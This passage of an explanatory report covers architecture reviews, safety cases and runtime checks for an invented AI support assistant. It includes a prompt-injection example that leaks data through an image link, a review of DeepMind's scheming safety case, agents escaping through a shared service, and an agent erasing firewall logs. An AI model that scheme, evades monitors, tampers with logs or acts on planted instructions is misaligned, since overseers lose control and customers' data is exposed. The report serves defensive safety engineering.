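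Tetteh and colleagues also had trouble deciding when two descriptions refer to the same thing, a problem that affects every study of coverage. An early version of their tool reported complete disagreement between two models only because they used different names for the same controllers. Comparing the words used worked better, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when comparing meanings. If the person comparing two reviews made the same mistake, the fish calculation would give a total that was much too high, because the estimate rises as the overlap shrinks.

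### Comparing STPA with older methods

The coverage figures for STRIDE can't be applied to STPA, because STPA looks for different problems and starts from a different diagram. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA takes less time than older hazard analyses needs its own test. A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to STPA or to an older method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the component failures that could cause it. The teams would analyse the same system, and judges who didn't know which method each team had used would compare the results with a list of hazards that none of the teams had seen.

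The judges would have to look at more than the number of hazards, because a simple count would have been inflated by the many overlapping hazards that Hong and colleagues had to merge in their trail assistant analysis. They would also need a list that includes both broken parts and unsafe interactions between working parts. A list drawn only from past component failures would favour fault trees, and one drawn only from accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's would favour STPA.

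### From flaws found to incidents prevented

Companies pay for reviews to prevent incidents, but none of these studies measured whether systems, with or without AI, had fewer incidents after a review. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* cites earlier research in which practitioners agreed that threat analysis makes a product more secure. Such opinions are useful but may be unreliable, since the students in 2015 also thought their reviews had gone well. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note that few studies examine how organisations use threat modelling in practice.

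Measuring how reviews affect incidents would be difficult. Suppose 10% of unreviewed systems have a serious incident each year and a review halves that to 5%. A study would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to assign reviews at random, because teams that choose to have one are probably more careful in other ways. A review also often leads a team to improve its logging, so a reviewed system might record more incidents because staff notice more of them.

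Until someone runs such a study, the case for reviews rests on the flaws they find. Every team in the 2015 and 2021 studies found some real threats, and fixing a flaw before release is usually cheaper than dealing with it afterwards. But teams typically found between a third and two thirds of the threats in the answer keys, which were also incomplete, so a review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a design is sound.

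A team can measure its own reviewers on a small scale by planting flaws in a copy of its design documents. The kettle shop could plant ten, including a missing refund limit, an account number supplied by the model, and notes in memory with no source. If a reviewer finds six, the coverage is 60% for flaws of that kind. At least half of the planted flaws should involve the model, the memory or the adapter, because a reviewer with an old catalogue might miss all of these even after finding every missing password.

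## What a review can support in a safety case

A team that has reviewed its design still has to decide whether the system may run, knowing that the reviewers probably missed something. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear energy set out the grounds for such a decision in a safety case. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, an argument for that claim, and the evidence that supports the argument. An architecture review can supply some of this evidence, and how much depends on what the team claims.

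### An argument for one transition

"The support assistant is safe" is too broad to argue for. The kettle shop could start with one transition, the sending of an email:

*Claim: no customer record leaves the shop in an email from the assistant unless the recipient is authorised to have it.*

For this assistant, only the customer a record describes is authorised to receive it. If the assistant can access only the logged-in customer's records and can email only that customer, a record can reach only the customer it describes, whatever the model writes.

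That version of the argument has a gap. A forum post could instruct the model to put the customer's order details in an image address, as in the OpenClaw case. The email would go to the right person, but their mail program might pass the details to the attacker. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because it could make the claim false even though the argument looks sound. The shop can address this by having the email connector remove images and links to outside sites, which adds a seventh premise to the argument.

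| Premise | Main evidence | What the shop would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Every email from the assistant goes through the email connector | Review | The diagram, the code, and who holds credentials for the mail server |
| The connector sends only to the address on the logged-in customer's account | Review | The code that fills in the address |
| The assistant can look up only that customer's records | Review | The permissions on the order database |
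| The connector removes images and links to outside sites | Review, then testing | The code, then its handling of links written in unusual ways |
| No other customer's record reaches the reply through memory, documents or the adapter | Testing | Attempts to draw such details out of the assistant |
| The address on the account belongs to the customer | Operational records | Reports of stolen accounts and misdirected emails |
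| The live system matches the reviewed design | Operational records | Configuration checks and logs |

The premise about memory, documents and the adapter is the weakest. Models sometimes reproduce text from their training, so the refund adapter could put another customer's address in a reply without any lookup. A reviewer can find this route by asking where each component's data comes from, but only tests can indicate how often data leaks through it. The shop would do better to strip names, addresses and order numbers from the transcripts before training. A reviewer could then check that the stripping step exists, and the safety case would depend less on the tests.

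The seven premises don't include a claim that the model will ignore planted instructions. If the shop relied on a classifier to spot other people's details in outgoing emails, it could no longer claim that *no* record leaves, only that leaks stay below some rate, such as one email in 10,000. An architecture review can't support a claim about a rate.

The argument also fails if any one premise is false. Suppose the shop is 95% confident in each of them and its doubts are unrelated:

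0.95⁷ = 70%

So a claim can be fairly shaky even when each of its seven premises looks solid. This claim also covers only email. Records could leave through the chat window or the payment connector too, so a claim about the whole shop would need another premise, that somebody has listed every exit. Only a review can support that premise, and reviewers often miss a third or more of what they are looking for.

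### How outsiders reviewed DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument ran roughly as follows:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
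- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

For the claim about what Gemini lacks, DeepMind relied on how the model performed in tests designed to stand in for the real abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. Each of them first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid simply adopting the group's opinion. They then checked the logic, drew their own model of the system, worked out routes to severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are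 structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for confirmation that it is safe.

The reviewers found gaps in the claim before they reached the evidence. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so they had to adopt their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

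The reviewers also attacked DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. The harm came from access to a privileged route and the failure of ordinary checks. DeepMind's premise rested on the assumption that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute that assumption.

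The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use.

### Why a description of the model was too thin

DeepMind's argument treated the system as a model that takes in text and produces text while people watch over it. Barrett and colleagues call this framing understandable, since a model that lacks the abilities needed for scheming can't scheme. But they consider it "too thin" for a strong claim about deployment, because the other components can supply abilities that the model lacked when tested alone.

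A model that shows little situational awareness in a short test may gain a great deal from its system prompt, its memory and the documents it retrieves over several weeks of work. Stealth can also come partly from the surrounding software. An agent can carry out a harmful plan as a long series of file reads and small configuration changes, none of which is suspicious enough to trigger an alert. The reviewers identified these possibilities by reasoning and did not demonstrate them on Gemini, but a safety case that depends on the model lacking these capabilities has to address them.

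They therefore drew a system with eleven components in four layers.

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The people who set the tasks; the people who review the work and can intervene |
| Orchestration | The software that runs the agent; the assembly of its context; its memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access policy; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logging; escalation and incident response |

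DeepMind's tests examined one of the eleven, the language model.

The reviewers recommend combining two views of such a system. An architectural view shows which components belong to the system and where its boundary lies. A control-loop view, as used in STPA, shows how supervision, feedback and intervention are supposed to work. The kettle shop's email argument needs both. The architectural view supports the premise that every email goes through the connector. The control-loop view is needed for the premise that an account's address belongs to the customer, because that premise depends on whether feedback about stolen accounts reaches anyone at the shop. Barrett and colleagues also separate the person who examines outputs from the person with authority to stop the system. At the shop, the employee who reads complaints may have no power to withdraw an adapter.

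The model covers only the system in operation. Before using it, the shop would have to extend it to cover the training pipeline and the evaluator that approves new adapters.

The review has limits. DeepMind may hold internal documents that fill some of the gaps. The reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, so they applied the stricter standard required for deployment. Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they followed, so their view that it worked well is not independent. But the objection to testing only one component out of eleven doesn't depend on the method, and anyone can check it against DeepMind's paper.

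### How a running system departs from its design

Even a complete description of a system starts to go out of date once people use and change it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an invented purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when the agent is deployed. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

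A review of the original design could have found the excessive access, but not the other agents' reliance on this agent, which developed later.

Permissions can also become outdated within a single session. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent obtains its authorisation at start-up and keeps using it after an attacker has taken over one of its components. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned about reusing old checks in this way.

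The kettle shop could depart from its reviewed design in several ordinary ways. Someone in marketing connects the order database to a newsletter agent, which sends email through a different service. A developer gives the assistant access to all orders while fixing a bug and forgets to revoke the access. A supplier adds a "share this order" function to a tool the shop already uses. The model's provider replaces the model but keeps its name. None of them would think they were changing the shop's safety case, but the newsletter agent, the database access and the sharing function each give records a new way to leave.

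### Which changes should reopen a review

Repeating the whole review after every change would be too much work for a team to keep up. The written argument shows which premises a change affects, so the team can recheck only those. Rewording a greeting in the system prompt, for example, affects none of the seven premises in the email argument, so that argument still holds.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case list its triggers for reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. It should also state the model version, the setting and the level of capability beyond which the case no longer holds. DeepMind's safety case covered the model's immediate successors for four months, and the reviewers objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable. Developers spend those months improving models' planning and situational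 awareness because customers want both, and these improvements would also undermine an argument from inability.

For the shop's email claim, the triggers might look like this.

| Change | Premise in doubt | How the shop would notice | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted agent can reach customer records | Every email goes through the connector | Compare the list of approved agents with the credentials in use | Block the agent, then trace its data flows |
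| The assistant's database access widens | It can look up only one customer's records | Compare live permissions with the approved ones every day | Restore the limit and repeat the lookup tests |
| A tool is new or has changed | Every email goes through the connector | Keep an approved list of tools and versions | Trace every flow into and out of the tool |
| A new adapter or base model enters service | No other customer's record reaches the reply | Compare versions at start-up | Repeat the tests for leaked details |
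| Business customers start sharing accounts | The address belongs to the customer | Staff have to report it | Review the claim itself |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | Depends on the attack | Follow security advisories | Review the premises it affects |

Software can detect most of these changes but not the one about shared accounts. The code, permissions and model would stay the same, but an email to the account's address could now reach a colleague who has no right to see the order.

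### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A configuration check compares the live settings with the approved ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep a trusted register of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Denying access is a much better control than periodic comparison, because with a monthly check the newsletter agent could run for weeks before anyone noticed it. The agencies also recommend logging every change to identities and privileges, and auditing those logs for drift.

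A configuration check can find only departures from the written design. At OpenAI, the agents escaped through a shared service that staff had installed deliberately, so comparing the system with its approved design would have found nothing wrong. Runtime records can reveal a mistake in the design itself because they show what happened, including actions the design allowed.

At the shop, the mail server and the email connector each keep a log. If the server sent 4,210 emails for the assistant in a week and the connector recorded only 4,198, then 12 emails bypassed the connector and the first premise is false. The shop could also add an invented customer to its database. No email should contain that customer's details, so finding them in a scan of outgoing mail proves that something has gone wrong. A scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since a leak might involve other records or disguise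 the text.

These records are useful only if the agent can't alter them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs.

### When two checks count as one

Teams often add a second check and assume that the risk falls accordingly. Suppose the shop runs two classifiers over its outgoing emails to look for other customers' details, and each misses 10% of the emails that contain them. The share that gets past both is:

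share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the misses are independent: 10% × 10% = 1%

If the misses coincide: 10% × 100% = 10%

Each of the two classifiers misses 10% of leaking emails. Out of 1,000 such emails, 10 would get past both classifiers if their misses were independent and 100 if they coincided, in which case the second classifier would add nothing. Testing each classifier separately can't distinguish these cases, because each has the same 10% miss rate in both.

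The shop has to run both classifiers on the same emails and see how the second does on those the first missed. With 100 leaking emails, the first classifier would miss about ten. If the second caught all ten, its true miss rate on emails the first misses could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The pair might then miss 2.6% of leaks, even if the first classifier's miss rate is exactly 10%. Catching all 100 emails therefore isn't enough to justify a claim that the pair misses only 1% of leaks.

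Two classifiers can share blind spots, as can a judge and the model it checks, and an attacker makes this worse by looking for emails that get past both classifiers. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. They apply similar reasoning to DeepMind's tests of stealth, which were not fully independent and so gave weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would have.

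The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Three agents that each miss 10% of bad requests would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if all three ran on the same model and accepted the same forged document. Overlapping controls are still worth having, but a safety case shouldn't multiply their miss rates until somebody has tested the controls together.

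Enforced controls can share a weakness too. The limit on lookups and the limit on recipients are separate pieces of code, but a thief who logs in as a customer and changes the account's email address gets past both.

### What official guidance asks a team to document

The joint guidance is the most detailed of the recent official documents on agents. Together, its recommendations would require a team to keep a register of agents' identities and roles, a register of outside components, and an approved list of tools and versions. The guidance advises organisations buying agents to consult the American guidance on software bills of materials, which list the parts inside a piece of software. When one agent delegates authority to another, the agencies want a record of who granted it and when it expires. They also want defined control flows, a named owner for each system's risks, threat modelling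 based on current lists such as OWASP's, and regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures. Their ideas for future risks include system-theoretic analysis, the family of methods STPA belongs to.

They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. If the kettle shop followed this advice strictly, it would keep the assistant away from all customer records, and the assistant would have very little to do. If the shop gives it access anyway, it has even more reason to write down its argument for doing so.

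The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing control overlays, which are more specific. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of security controls selected from a catalogue such as NIST's SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system and issued with guidance. NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They will cover components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings, so a team that uses them will need an inventory that lists more than its model's name.

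NIST aimed to publish its first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The page's title had changed because an executive order of September 2026 required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A company that runs agents can use the plan to see what NIST will cover, but it can't yet check its documents against a finished overlay.

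Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. Its addendum on agents, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), is for system owners, who are better placed than a model's developer to know which tools and data the model can reach. The agency released the addendum for public consultation in June 2026, so the details may change.

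### Whether all this becomes paperwork

A company could keep all of these registers and still not understand its system. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case doesn't by itself ensure that decision-makers understand the risks. They write that it helps only where people treat it as a way to build understanding rather than a document they have to deliver.

Their own review gives the objection some support. It took about four person-months to produce a single round of comments. The six reviewers had already noted many of the main concerns on first reading, before the structured work began. Two of them tried a formal method for weighing the evidence and found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The structured analysis also left out some good early doubts, including the point that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

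This supports short reviews more than it supports having no reviews. The first readings worked because several people read separately, and those with more experience of AI and safety work spotted problems more readily. DeepMind had also set out its argument step by step, so outsiders could see that a term was undefined and that a premise had little support. They could not have checked a general assurance that the model was safe.

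A team's response when a premise turns out to be false is a fair test of whether its safety case is just paperwork. If widening the kettle shop assistant's database access stops the assistant until somebody approves the change, the premise about lookups has a practical effect. If the change only adds a line to a monthly report, the premise probably has none. Barrett and colleagues suggest a quicker test, in which outside reviewers decide which part of the case is weakest and then ask the developer the same question. A manager who approved the release and can't name a weak part probably hasn't read the case closely.
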